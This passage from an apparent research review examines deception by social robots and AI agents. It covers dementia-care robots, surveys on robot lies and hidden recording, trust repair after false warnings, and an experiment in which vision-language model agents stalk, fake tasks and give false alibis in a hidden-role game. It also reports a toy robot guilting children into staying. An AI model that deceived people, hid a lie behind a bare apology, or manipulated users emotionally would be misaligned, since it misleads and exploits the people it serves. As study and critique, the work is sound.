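Max could falsely believe that Paro is an animal, which the introduction denied, or that Paro likes him, which the staff encouraged. Telling him that Paro is a robot can correct the first belief without correcting the second. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2019), Kathy Martyn, a lecturer in health sciences, insists that her team always presents Paro as a robotic seal. The same article reports that many practitioners nevertheless let patients who cannot tell the difference cuddle what they believe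 is a real pet.

Sparrow would object that Max's pleasure rests on a delusion. It may, or Max could be playing, as people do with a puppet. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether Max could still step back and recognise the game, which we cannot tell from the scene. The Sharkeys would ask what happens to Max next. If he smiles and goes to lunch, the false belief has done him little harm. If he refuses lunch because the seal has not eaten, staff should correct the belief or take the robot away, even though nobody intended the harm.

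Danaher distinguishes feigned feelings from hidden capacities. The sensors that let Paro respond to Max's voice and touch could also record him, and secretly recording him would wrong him even if he had never believed in the seal's affection. It therefore mattered that he was told about the whiskers. For Coeckelbergh and Sætra, the remark that Paro likes Max matters most, because a person made it. If the speaker meant it literally, it is an ordinary false statement, and the robot's movements serve as evidence for it.

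Max can accept or refuse the seal, and staff can respect a refusal. But he may not be able to agree to being misled, because he would have to understand and remember that the affection is false. Wang and colleagues note that carers and researchers usually decide for people with dementia without asking them. An alternative would be to ask people soon after their diagnosis, while they can still weigh the question, whether they would later want a robot pet that they might take for real.

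The people who decide may also benefit. A calm patient makes a ward easier to run, and the maker of a robot seal gains when a hospital buys one. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports that Tombot markets its robot dog Jennie to the elderly and is seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Max may benefit too, but a deception is other-oriented only if it serves him, and people can easily mistake the convenience of a quiet ward for his welfare.

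Sparrow and Sparrow (2006, *In The Hands Of Machines*) expect economic pressure in aged care to make robots a replacement for human contact, which would be bad for residents even if the robots worked well. Max would probably lose out at that point. In his scene, a member of staff is sitting with him, and much of the fun comes from their conversation. Of the 22 reviewed studies that specified whether anyone was helping with the session, 20 also had a helper present, so their results are poor evidence for leaving people alone with a robot.

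Wang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which staff consider the person's condition that day, introduce the robot by describing what it does, and go along with a mistaken belief if it arises, without encouraging it. Under this rule, Max's staff were right to mention the sensors but should have let him decide whether the seal liked him.

### Four levels of pretence

In 2026, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, proposed a scheme for deciding how much pretence a use can justify. It classifies a system by what it claims about itself, through speech, appearance or behaviour:

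| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it would be permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A silent cleaning robot | No deception to justify |
| 1 | Human likeness, while reminding people that it is a machine | An assistant that describes itself as "just a robot" | The standard for most uses |
| 2 | Also agency, such as aims of its own | An exercise coach that "believes in" the patient | With a strong reason, such as better health or learning |
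| 3 | Also selfhood, including emotions and desires | A robot that tells a suicidal person it will miss them | Only in rare, life-or-death cases |

At every level, Babel and colleagues require explicit consent from the user or a guardian, after a conversation about the purpose, methods and risks. They add that Level 3 may already conflict with the European Union's AI Act, which bans harmful manipulation and requires systems to disclose that they are AI.

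Existing care robots would find the scheme hard to meet. Winkle and colleagues' "higher risk" coach claimed an emotion when it said it was pleased to meet people. Strictly, that puts it at Level 3, although Babel and colleagues give exercise coaches as an example of Level 2. The more honest coach scored well, which suggests that removing the claims of emotion would do little harm.

Paro is harder to classify. It looks like a seal and never speaks, which suggests Level 0. But Babel and colleagues also hold that any machine that communicates emotions through movement claims a human quality. By that standard, Paro would belong at Level 3 because it responds lovingly to a caress, and comforting a lonely patient is not enough to justify a claim at that level. The framework also covers only what the system claims, so it would not cover what the staff member said when telling Max that Paro liked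 him.

The levels also miss false praise. In Shim and Arkin's experiment, the monitor that turned green after a wrong answer gave the same false information as the robot, but it would count as Level 0, "no deception", because it made no claim to human qualities. The levels measure pretence about what a machine is, and a machine that is open about being a machine can still deceive a patient about their test results.

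Consent creates a further difficulty at Level 3. Babel and colleagues give the example of a robot that gets a patient to take medicine by saying, "I'll be very upset if you don't." A patient who has agreed to this in advance knows that the robot will not be upset. If the plea still works, it works as a performance and doesn't require a false belief. If it works only because the patient has forgotten the conversation, as someone with dementia may, then the patient has permitted the deception but is still deceived when it happens.

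## Lies, hidden recording and apologies: how people judge a robot that deceived them

Danaher excuses most robots that display feelings they lack but condemns robots that hide what they can do. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested whether other people make the same distinction. They wrote a short story for each of Danaher's three types of deception and analysed answers from 498 people recruited online, each of whom had read one story.

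In the first story, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her household robot when her husband will be home. He died three years ago, but she cannot remember this. The robot tells her he will be home soon.

In the second, Alex rents a holiday house that a robot cleans. The robot seems to have no other function, but it records video while it works, including when Alex is there.

In the third scenario, a robot in a home goods store is helping an employee called Anita carry a large couch. It cannot feel anything, but it complains that it will be sore tomorrow and that the two of them are underpaid. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to take its place.

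| Story | Readers who called the robot deceptive | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to +100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | 93 of 169 | 62.4 | +22.7 |
| Secret recording | 117 of 161 | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| Complaint of soreness | 92 of 166 | 60.4 | −39.3 |

(The published counts cover 496 of the 498 people.)

Readers found the lie and the complaint about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points. The story people read accounted for 35% of the variation in approval but only 6% of the variation in how deceptive they found the robot. Perceived deceptiveness was therefore a poor predictor of approval across these stories.

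Readers also disagreed more than the averages show. Approval of the lie to Maria had a standard deviation of 59 points, so many readers probably disapproved of it.

Rosero and colleagues predicted that readers of the couch story would be unsure more often than the others, because philosophers disagree about whether a displayed feeling deceives anyone. The results did not support this prediction, as 38 readers of that story answered "not sure", compared with 38 readers of the lie and 32 readers of the recording.

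People may use "deceptive" partly as a word of blame. A deliberate false statement is the clearest case of deception, yet 38 of the 169 people who read about the lie to Maria said it was not deceptive. The cleaning robot stated nothing false, but only 12 of the 161 people who read about it said it was not deceptive. If disapproval raises the deceptiveness rating, the two ratings are not independent.

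### Why people condemned the recording and not the lie

Rosero and colleagues also asked, "How would you justify what the robot did?" Because the question presupposes that a justification exists, refusals to give one are more informative than the justifications people offered.

| Story | Gave one of the common justifications | Said nothing could justify it | Mentioned programming, or said a robot cannot deceive |
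|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | 98 | 10 | 14 |
| Secret recording | 38 | 58 | 25 |
| Complaint of soreness | 45 | 38 | 46 |

For the lie, 64 people wrote about preventing harm and 34 about sparing Maria's feelings. For the recording, 15 suggested that the owner wanted to check the cleaning, and only 23 mentioned security, even though the story had made it a fairly obvious excuse by mentioning a string of robberies in the area.

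The most obvious difference between the two cases is who benefits. The lie told to Maria is meant to help her, so it is other-oriented deception in Shim and Arkin's sense. Alex gets nothing from the recording. Rosero and colleagues suggest that readers saw the recording as a betrayal because the robot used its housekeeping role as cover while it served somebody else.

The stories also differ in the alternatives to deception. According to the text, Maria will ask again if the robot ignores her, and it cannot call her doctor every time, so it must tell her either a painful truth or a comforting lie. The text omits a third option, asking Maria to talk about her husband, which would have been neither cruel nor false. By contrast, nothing stopped the owner of the rental house from telling Alex about the camera.

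Some of the disapproval is probably about the filming itself rather than the deception. If the robot had announced that it was filming and then filmed Alex getting out of the shower, most people would still object. The score of −74.6 therefore combines objections to secrecy and to surveillance, which cannot be separated using a single story.

A similar case has occurred with real robots. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* recounts a report by MIT Technology Review that test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner took pictures of people at home, including young children and someone on the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures for use as training data, and some ended up in social media groups. iRobot answered that the people had accepted this in their user agreements. They may have given legal consent, but a person can sign such an agreement and still believe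 that the vacuum cleaner is only cleaning when it is also taking pictures.

The couch story is harder to interpret. Of the 45 people who gave a common justification, 44 said that the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers. In the exercise study by Winkle and colleagues, hardly anyone objected to the friendly robot's feigned feelings. The contrast may be due to the outcomes, since Winkle's participants got encouragement, whereas the robot's complaint in the couch story meant that a human had to carry the couch.

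### Whom people blamed

Rosero and colleagues asked participants whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. For the secret recording, 111 people named the owner or manager of the house, 16 named the programmer or creator, and 32 said that nobody else had. Rosero and colleagues conclude in their abstract that people trace hidden-state deception to "the designers", but far more people named the owner or manager. Blaming the owner is still consistent with Sætra, who counts the owner among the possible authors of a robot's deception.

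For the other two stories, most people blamed nobody else (132 for the lie and 123 for the complaint). The programmer was the most common alternative, with 36 and 21 mentions. Some people pointed out that the robot was only following its program but still did not call the programmer deceptive.

The simplest explanation is that the recording story has an obvious human to blame, the owner of the rental house, who presumably bought the robot and may watch the video. In Maria's story, someone provided the robot, but readers aren't told who. To find out whether people blame humans more for hidden capacities in particular, the researchers would have to give all three stories an equally visible owner.

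A robot could also shield the people behind it from blame. Rosero and colleagues cite an experiment in which students got harsh feedback while preparing for an exam. The students put less blame on an agent they thought someone had programmed beforehand than on an avatar they thought represented a person responding live. If this holds for robots, a company that wants to mislead its customers has a reason to use a robot to do it.

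### What a written story leaves out

Each type of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differed in setting, victim, stakes and outcome. The results therefore show what people think of a lie to a widow with dementia, a hidden camera in a rental house and a robot that gets out of carrying a couch. They are weaker evidence about Danaher's three types in general. A robot that lied to Maria so that a relative could sell her house would presumably score far below +22.7. A robot that secretly monitored her to detect falls might score well above −74.6.

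Rosero and colleagues list this among the study's limitations and recommend creating templates that need only small changes to present any of the three types. They also checked which behaviour each reader had in mind while answering. Between 60% and 72% explicitly named the intended behaviour, so some of the others may have been rating something else.

Readers also know more than the person being deceived, because they are told that the husband is dead and that the robot is filming. Alex does not know about the camera or that there is anything to judge, and might discover it weeks later and feel something that a five-minute questionnaire cannot produce. For this reason, Esposito and colleagues' systematic review excluded studies in which participants only observed other people being deceived in imaginary scenarios. Such studies are useful for writing rules because they can show which deceptions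 people condemn in principle, but they cannot show whether someone who has been deceived will keep using the robot.

### A false warning on the way to hospital

In an experiment by Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), *Lying About Lying*, the participants were the ones deceived. They drove a simulated car, rushing a friend to hospital, and read that the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, a robotic assistant told them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the limit of 20 miles per hour. On arrival they learned that there had been no police. They then asked the robot why it had given them false information, as the script required, and got one of five replies:

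| Condition | What the robot replied | Apologised? | Admitted deceiving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | It was sorry for deceiving the driver | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional | It was sorry from the bottom of its heart and asked for forgiveness | Yes | Yes |
| Explanatory | It had expected an upset driver to be reckless and had lied to slow them down | Yes | Yes |
| Basic, no admission | It was sorry | Yes | No |
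| No apology | The driver had arrived | No | No |

Twenty people took part in person and 341 online. The robot's warning reduced speeding. With the robot, 45% of the people in person and 31% of those online did not speed, compared with 11% of people who drove the same route without a robot. Online, the odds of not speeding were about 3.6 times as high with the robot as without it. People who complied in person often said they did so because the robot probably knew more about the situation than they did.

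Esposito and colleagues write in their review that the last figure, 11%, is the share of the people without a robot who "exceeded speed limits". That cannot be right, because it would mean that 89% obeyed the limit unprompted and that a warning about police made people drive faster.

The 45% is nine of twenty people, so the difference between the two settings could easily be due to chance and is poor evidence that a robot persuades better in person.

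Trust fell in every condition, and no reply fully restored it. But the replies differed online, where trust fell least after the bare "sorry" without an admission. Here too the review reports the opposite, that this apology left trust significantly lower than the others did. The mix-up probably comes from the measure, which was the change in trust between questionnaires given before and after the drive, so a smaller number meant that people lost less trust.

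### Why leaving out the lie can help

All the drivers knew that the warning had been false, but not all of them knew that it had been a lie. Sensors make mistakes, so a person who hears "I'm sorry" after a false alarm will naturally assume that a sensor was wrong. The students who heard Nico announce a false result in rock-paper-scissors also assumed it was a mistake, and blamed a misread gesture.

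In the three replies that admitted deception, the robot therefore apologised and also revealed that it had misled the driver on purpose. This was bad news for a driver who had assumed a faulty sensor. Trust may have been lower after these replies only because people dislike having been lied to, and the bare apology did not reveal the lie. The lower trust does not show that people dislike honest apologies.

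Psychologists who study trust between people distinguish failures of competence from failures of integrity. A taxi driver who takes a wrong turn has made a mistake, while one who takes a longer route to raise the fare has cheated. An apology can suggest that the driver will do better next time, but if the longer route was deliberate, it also confirms that the driver was dishonest. When a robot apologizes without admitting that it lied, people can take the lie for a mistake.

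This advantage should disappear once people know about the lie from another source. If the driver has read in the news that the manufacturer programs its cars to invent police patrols, a bare "sorry" omits the admission the driver wants and looks like a second deception. Rogers and colleagues did not test this case, since their drivers learned of the lie only from the robot's reply. They found that the explanation repaired trust best among the replies that admitted the deception.

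Without the explanation, the false warning has no visible purpose, and Esposito and colleagues class it as neither helpful nor harmful to the driver. The explanation makes it a lie for the driver's own safety, much like the lie to Maria. But the driver could dispute this, because the robot slowed the car down while the friend was dying.

The emotional reply has a different problem, which is that the robot apologises for a false statement about police by displaying remorse it does not have. In Danaher's terms, it follows an external-state deception with a superficial-state one. The same issue arises in Rosero's (2023) online study of 1,565 people, which the review also covers. People blamed a robot less when it justified its behaviour by mental states, such as things it wanted. If the robot wanted nothing, that justification was also deceptive.

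For a manufacturer that cares only about trust ratings, the best policy in this experiment was to have the robot apologise without admitting that it had lied. Rogers (2024), in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, argues that a robot designed to learn from people may come to lie as they do, because people often lie successfully. A robot that learned from its users' trust could similarly learn to apologise without admitting the lie, even if nobody chose that policy.

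### Repair after mistakes, and why it may not carry over

Most research on how robots can regain trust concerns mistakes. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises this research optimistically, reporting that explanations, apologies and promises to improve have consistently worked best, that detailed explanations work better than generic ones, and that combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective repairs.

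Other summaries are less encouraging. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) calls the results mixed, and reports that after three violations no strategy fully restored people's belief in a robot's ability or integrity. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert at the University of Michigan conducted a meta-analysis of 22 studies and found that apologies often fall short (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). They included only studies in which one robot attempted no repair. This is the right comparison, because an apology can work better than a denial and still work no better than saying nothing.

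Both views agree with the driving experiment that a repair rarely restores trust fully. The advice to explain in detail applies less well to lies than to mistakes. A detailed explanation of a mistake ("my camera confused a parked van with a police car") assures people that the robot was trying to help them, while an equally detailed explanation of a lie reveals that the robot judged the driver unfit to hear the truth. A robot that has made a mistake can also promise to be more accurate and be believed, but promises are less convincing after a lie because the person has just learned that the robot's statements may be false.

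It is often hard to tell whether an experiment has measured people's reaction to deception or to incompetence. In a study by Rossi and Rossi (2023), again described in the review, a robot gave 37 people wrong suggestions in a memory card game. They found it less reliable than an honest robot and had less faith in its abilities. The researchers called this deception, but to a player a deliberately wrong suggestion looks the same as a mistake, so the poor advice alone could explain the loss of trust.

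### A robot that blames its partner

Sometimes people already know the truth when a robot lies to them. In *It's not my Fault!*, Wijnen, Coenen and Grzyb (2017) had a robot deny its own mistake and blame the human working with it. Fourteen people aged 18 to 30 took part. The researchers measured trust partly with a trust game, in which a player decides how many tokens to give a partner who may or may not give some back. This has an advantage over a questionnaire, because people who say they trust a robot may still refuse to rely on it.

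Esposito and colleagues report that people gave the robot significantly fewer tokens after it blamed them. They also rated it as less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible. Their ratings of its intelligence and human likeness did not change significantly.

This fits the explanation of the bare apology. Leaving out the truth helped the robot in the car because the drivers could not see why the warning had been false. A person who knows that they did not make the mistake will recognize the robot's denial as false.

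But the lie was also an accusation, and people dislike being accused whether or not the accuser is lying. A robot that sincerely but wrongly blamed its partner might lose as many tokens. A robot that denied its mistake and blamed a loose cable would be a useful comparison, because it would lie without accusing anyone.

Wijnen and colleagues tested only 14 people, so the unchanged ratings are weak evidence of no effect. In the much larger Battleship study by Ullman and colleagues, cheating slightly raised the robot's intelligence rating. Wijnen and colleagues could not have detected so small an effect, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

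### From one robot to robots in general

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* raises the broader worry that people who discover a deception may hold the developers responsible and lose trust in robots as a whole. Honest manufacturers would then lose people's trust because of dishonest ones. Saadon, Megidish and Erel (2025) studied this kind of generalization by examining how being cheated by two simple, non-humanoid robots affects people's attitudes to robots in general. Using robots without faces is a sensible choice, because many of the robots that people will meet at work or in shops will not look human either.

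Distrust may not always spread after a robot is found to have lied. In a whack-a-mole game run by Vázquez and colleagues, a robot referee lied to even out the scores. After the researchers revealed this, players were still willing to play again, and they accepted lying by this robot more readily than lying by robots in general. This may be because they had met the referee and knew its lies were about points in a game, while "robots in general" could include one that lies about a diagnosis.

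That result suggests that people judge a robot they know by what its lie did to them, which fits the gap between Maria's robot and Alex's. But the study was small and the lie was trivial. The worry about lost trust concerns cases like the leaked Roomba pictures, which would give the people affected good reason to wonder what their other devices were recording.

### Should a lying robot look nervous?

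These repairs all come after the deception, but in *RoboLeaks*, Esposito and colleagues propose that a robot should give itself away while it is lying. When people lie, they sometimes show signs of strain that they do not fully control, which psychologists call leakage. The researchers want to program such signs into robots that tell kind lies. They expect the robot to seem more human and more transparent, and so lose less trust than a robot that lies smoothly.

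The proposed test uses Mastermind, a game in which a student has eight to twelve turns to guess a hidden row of four coloured pegs. After each guess, the robot uses smaller pegs to show how close it was. The robot also comments on the student's play, and in two of the three conditions it praises the student whether or not they deserve it. The idea comes from Shim and Arkin's experiment with false praise.

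The robot would be a Furhat, a talking head with an animated face projected onto it. In one condition it would deliver the false praise calmly and with steady eye contact. In another, it would:

- widen its eyes as if afraid
- blink 50% more often, at irregular intervals
- raise its voice by 10 to 15 hertz on words within the praise
- repeat or correct some words
- pause for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and add fillers such as "uh"

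In the control condition, the robot would give accurate, neutral feedback. Every student would first spend time with the robot behaving normally, because they could recognise its nervous voice only if they had already heard its calm one.

Esposito and colleagues predict that students will find the nervous liar the most humanlike and intentional of the three robots, and will be most engaged and play best with it. They expect trust in it to fall between trust in the calm liar and trust in the honest robot.

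The obvious objection is that a staged sign of nerves is itself a deception, since the robot is not afraid or struggling to control its voice. When it widens its eyes while falsely praising the student's play, it adds a superficial-state deception to the false statement. The cue still gives the student information about the praise.

A robot's stammer could be a useful signal without being sincere. If the manufacturer explains that the robot stammers whenever its praise is false, people who know this won't be misled by the stammer. A small red light would do the same job without imitating fear, and probably better. Esposito and colleagues themselves note that research on signs of lying in humans is inconsistent, and that one comprehensive study found only a higher voice and wider pupils to be particularly reliable. People often miss the signs in each other and may miss them in a robot too.

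The proposal's two aims also conflict. The student has to recognise the cue as a sign of a lie for it to make the robot transparent, but the cue should look like a slip if it is to make the robot seem humanlike. Esposito and colleagues write of giving users "subconscious signals", but a signal that users don't consciously notice doesn't inform them. If the student does understand the cue, the praise no longer encourages them. Telling a student "that guess was poor, but keep going" would avoid the problem, though it would mean giving up the kind lie.

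The planned experiment could show whether the cues affect trust, but it would need changes to show why. It has no condition in which the robot stammers while giving honest praise, so a rise in perceived human likeness could come from the hesitations alone, whether or not they accompany a lie. The small pegs also complicate the results, because they stay accurate when the praise is false. A student who sees that all four colours are wrong and hears "great guess" can tell the praise is false without the robot's cues. The researchers would need to ask students after each turn whether they believed the praise, as well as how transparent the robot seemed.

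Whoever controls the robot could also switch off its leaked cues. People who had learned that their robot stammers when it lies would then be easier to fool than people who had never heard of such cues, because they would take a fluent voice as a sign of honesty.

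## Vision-language agents that deceive in a simulated world

In most of the experiments with people, someone decided in advance what the robot would lie about or when it would cheat. Agents run by a vision-language model can make more of these decisions themselves. Such a model is a general-purpose program that takes in text and images and produces text. Given pictures of its surroundings, the rules of a game and a goal, it can choose what to say and where to go.

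In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models play a version of the hidden-role game Among Us inside Minecraft, a video game set in a three-dimensional world of blocks. The agents have only simulated bodies, but besides lying they can stalk, hide and pretend to work.

### Six crewmates and two imposters

Two of the eight players are imposters, who know each other and try to kill the other six, the crewmates, without getting caught. Players cannot talk while they move around. Each crewmate has three tasks, each done by standing beside a station for some time, where other players can see them. Imposters have no tasks but can pretend to do one by standing at a station. After killing someone, an imposter has to wait three minutes before killing again.

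A meeting starts when a player reports a body or presses an emergency button. The game moves everyone still alive to a cafeteria, where each player can speak up to three times before a vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game, unless there is a tie.

The crewmates win by finishing all their tasks or by voting out both imposters. Dead crewmates continue their tasks as ghosts. The imposters win once the living crewmates no longer outnumber them, or if the match reaches its 200-step limit.

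In one match, an imposter called Olivia killed a crewmate, and at the next meeting the group voted out an innocent player. The imposters then faked tasks and followed possible victims for about eight steps without attacking. The model wrote in one plan during this time that "killing now risks losing game". The other imposter, James, then killed again. At the second meeting, James conceded that being near two bodies looked suspicious, gave an alibi that Olivia supported, and accused Steve, who had reported the latest body. The players voted Steve out, which left two crewmates against two imposters and ended the match.

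### What the model decides and what the researchers wrote

At each step, the model first chooses a type of action, such as moving, faking a task, reporting a body or killing. A second call to the model determines the details, and the software turns the decision into a short program that controls the character.

Much of the deceptive behaviour comes from this software. Before a kill, the character turns round so that the model can check a screenshot for witnesses. The character then turns back, and the model checks that the victim is in view. If the model sees a witness, the software calls off the attack. The escape after a kill is also scripted. The model judges whether anyone is watching, but Ahn and colleagues decided that it should check for witnesses.

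The instructions also vary in how much guidance on deception they give. One set, which James and Olivia had, calls the agent "a skilled liar" and explains six tactics with examples, such as naming a specific room and task as an alibi. The other gives only the rules and the agent's role, and Ahn and colleagues attribute any deception under it to the model's own reasoning. That is fair for lies told in meetings but less fair for fake tasks, because the instructions for choosing an action recommend them as "a core blending tactic" with either set.

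### Labelling 23 kinds of deception

Two of the researchers separately read the logs of 48 matches and listed the imposters' deceptive acts. One ended up with 23 kinds and the other with 28, and they merged the two lists into 23:

| Group | Number of kinds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | 2 | Faking a task, wandering about innocently |
| Pursuit and killing | 5 | Stalking a victim, checking for witnesses, fleeing |
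| Reporting | 4 | Ignoring a body, reporting one's own victim |
| Falsification | 8 | Inventing an alibi, accusing an innocent player |
| Equivocation | 2 | Conceding a small point, saying "trust me" |
| Concealment | 2 | Staying vague, voting against one's stated view |

The first three groups are non-verbal and the last three verbal. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then did the large-scale labelling. Ahn and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.79 between the two researchers and 0.71 between a researcher and the model. The model's agreement with people fell to 0.62 on two matches that it had played. An outsider who labelled five matches without seeing the list came up with 16 categories. These corresponded one to one with 8 of the 23 kinds and partly covered another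 11.

This is good agreement for such a subjective task, but consistent labels don't prove that every labelled act was deceptive. The labelling model also had private notes, unavailable to any player, describing what each imposter was doing and why. For stalking and fleeing, fixed code wrote those notes.

It also labelled only the imposters, so there is no record of how often honest crewmates wandered about or said something false. *QUACK* (2026) compared what vision-language agents said in a hidden-role game with the game's records. Even the strongest agent got 15.1% of its checkable claims about locations wrong, which suggests that honest errors are common. An imposter's false alibi may therefore sometimes be a mistake that happens to help it.

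### 192 matches with different components

In the first experiment, either GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B played both the imposters and the crewmates. Ahn and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four imposter components against two versions of the crewmates, running three matches of each pairing with each model. The imposters won 87 of the 192 matches, or 45%.

| Component | Setting with more imposter wins | Other setting |
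|---|---|---|
| Memory | A log of recent events: 47 of 96 | A running record of beliefs about each player: 40 of 96 |
| Planning | A strategy renewed every five steps: 48 of 96 | One step at a time: 39 of 96 |
| Reflection | A review after each meeting: 48 of 96 | None: 39 of 96 |
| Instructions | Rules only: 47 of 96 | Tactics with examples: 40 of 96 |

None of these differences is significant at the 5% level. Teaching the tactics did not reliably help, though two other models that Ahn and colleagues tried later won somewhat more often after being taught them.

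The memory result bears on whether a deceiver needs a theory of mind. Keeping a record of beliefs, which was meant to help an imposter track who suspected it, brought no detectable benefit. But both versions also kept a simpler suspicion score for each player, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracking beliefs.

Changing the crewmates' memory and planning made more difference, at least for one model. In Ahn and colleagues' tests, the win rate of GPT-4.1-mini's imposters fell from 60% to 25%, while the rate for Qwen3.6-27B's rose from 44% to 52%.

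Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception contributes more to winning than lying does. In these matches, the acts most strongly correlated with an imposter victory were checking for witnesses before a kill (+0.43) and fleeing afterwards (+0.41). But both are part of the software's routine for killing, and imposters win by killing. The labelling model recorded 3.2 witness checks per match, about the same as the 3.0 to 3.4 kills per match in an earlier pilot. The correlations may therefore reflect little more than imposters winning more often when they kill more.

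The crewmates won 105 matches, 98 by finishing their tasks and only 7 by voting out both imposters. The game was mostly a race between the crewmates' work and the imposters' killing. Lies could help the imposters win faster by getting innocent players voted out, but the imposters seldom needed them to avoid defeat. In a later test, Ahn and colleagues trained a small model on the play of winning crewmates. Against one stronger imposter model, its wins rose from 2 in 16 matches to 8 in 16, but the share of imposters voted out stayed at 19%.

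### Twelve models and the case for camouflage

The second experiment compared 12 models. Each played as the imposters against every model, including itself, and the imposters won about 54% of the 1,152 matches. Ahn and colleagues then labelled the matches of the three most and three least successful imposter models. The last two columns show what share of each model's labelled acts fell into the camouflage and falsification groups.

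| Model | Matches won as imposters | Camouflage | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 70.8% | 39.7% | 29.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 66.7% | 25.3% | 43.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 65.6% | 38.4% | 33.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 46.9% | 14.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.5% | 25.8% | 43.5% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 36.5% | 29.2% | 34.7% |

The top three models faked an average of 12.6 tasks per match, and the bottom three faked 1.9. Across the six models, winning rate correlated with the number of faked tasks (+0.72) and the share of camouflage (+0.54).

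With only six models, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and picking the best and worst performers tends to inflate the correlation. Ahn and colleagues use these figures for comparison, not as a statistical test. Kimi-K2.5 won 67% of its matches and Qwen3.5-9B won 37%, even though they had almost the same mix of camouflage and falsification.

The link is even weaker within individual matches. The correlation between the amount of camouflage and winning was −0.02 in the first experiment and +0.15 in the second, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

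Even a strong correlation would not show that camouflage helps imposters win. A long match gives an imposter more time to fake tasks, and a more capable model may both fake more and win more for other reasons. Models that did well as imposters also tended to do well as crewmates (a correlation of +0.71), which suggests that general skill at the game matters a great deal. By contrast, scores on MASK, a text-based test of whether models stay honest under pressure, did not significantly predict success as an imposter. To isolate the effect of camouflage, researchers could prevent a model from faking tasks in a random half of its matches.

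A skilled impostor has to see correctly and keep its role secret. Qwen3.5-9B called off one attack after reporting two witnesses who were not in the game. In a meeting, it announced, "I am James, I am the Imposter". Longer reasoning did not always help. When Ahn and colleagues had GPT-5-mini reason at greater length, its win rate in one set-up fell from 58% to 21%, because it kept waiting for a moment with no witnesses while the crewmates finished their tasks.

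The game's rules make one side's victory depend on hiding its role, so the matches show that models can deceive when a game rewards it, but not that they would start deceiving people while doing ordinary work. Ahn and colleagues call their results "game-bounded" for this reason, and add that faking a task may reflect competent play as much as deceptive skill.

### No kills from a first-person view

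All of these results depend on information that a physical robot would not normally have. Besides images, the software gave every agent a list of the other players' positions, including those of players behind walls or behind the agent, and kept each player's last known position.

In the pilot, Ahn and colleagues restricted the imposters' software so that it listed only players in the agent's current field of view, within 36 blocks and not hidden by walls, and stored no positions from one step to the next. In ten matches, five with each of two models, the imposters killed nobody. Their only win came when a match ran out of time. They rarely had a victim in view, and when they did, they usually lost sight of the player before they could strike. In GPT-4.1-mini's five matches, nobody called a meeting, so the imposters had no occasion to lie.

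Two intermediate versions, also with five matches each, help to show what was missing:

| What GPT-4.1-mini's imposters received | Kills per match | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| Images and positions across the map | 3.0 | 2 of 5 |
| Images and positions within 36 blocks | 2.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Positions across the map, no images | 0.2 | 0 of 5 |
| First-person view only | 0 | 0 of 5 |

The agents needed both the images and the positions. A physical robot would fall between the second and fourth rows, because it cannot see through walls but can easily remember where it last saw someone. Ahn and colleagues did not test that combination. A robot could also get something close to the full map from a building's security cameras.

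The ten matches show that the successful stalking and killing in the main experiments relied on a map, but they tested only two fairly small models, and stronger ones might not fail in the same way. The simulated bodies also made the task easier, since ready-made software found their routes. Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot, by contrast, lost 5 of its 20 trials because it failed to knock over the right markers.

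### Physical robots run by language models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether a physical robot run by a language or vision-language model would devise a deception and carry it out on people. The nearest equivalent to the Minecraft game is *POIROT* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which staged a murder mystery with 67 people and a robot half a metre tall. The robot used a language model to talk, but a hidden operator drove it, and it ran the game and handed out clues rather than playing a suspect.

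Researchers who study "language-model robots" can also deceive their participants. In *Can you be my mum?* (2025), 21 students tried to talk a small robot called Misty into breaking its rules. They believed a language model was answering them, but an operator was running the robot from a script.

In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of a robot that made small talk while working with people, a language model produced a misleading answer. One participant asked the robot whether it was the one they saw when walking past a nearby building, and it answered, "Yes, that's likely me." The researchers had given the model some fun facts about the robot and told it to make up more. They recommend that anyone running such a study get ethical approval for possible deception and tell participants afterwards that the robot's answers may be wrong.

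Here a physical robot made a false statement that no person had written, but it is a borderline case of deception. Nothing suggests that the model was pursuing a goal that required the participant to believe the statement. The case resembles the battery gauge stuck at "full", except that the researchers had asked the model to invent details. If invented details make people like a robot more, and its makers keep the feature for that reason, Bond and Robinson's definition would begin to apply.

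The clearest example on sale is Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with an animated face, sold for children aged five to ten. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), adult researchers talked to Miko 3 and other toys that run on language models. When a researcher asked how it would feel if they left, Miko 3 said, "I would feel very sad if you went away". When another asked, "Can I go now?", it looked scared, put its hands to its face, moved its body as if shaking its head, and suggested another activity.

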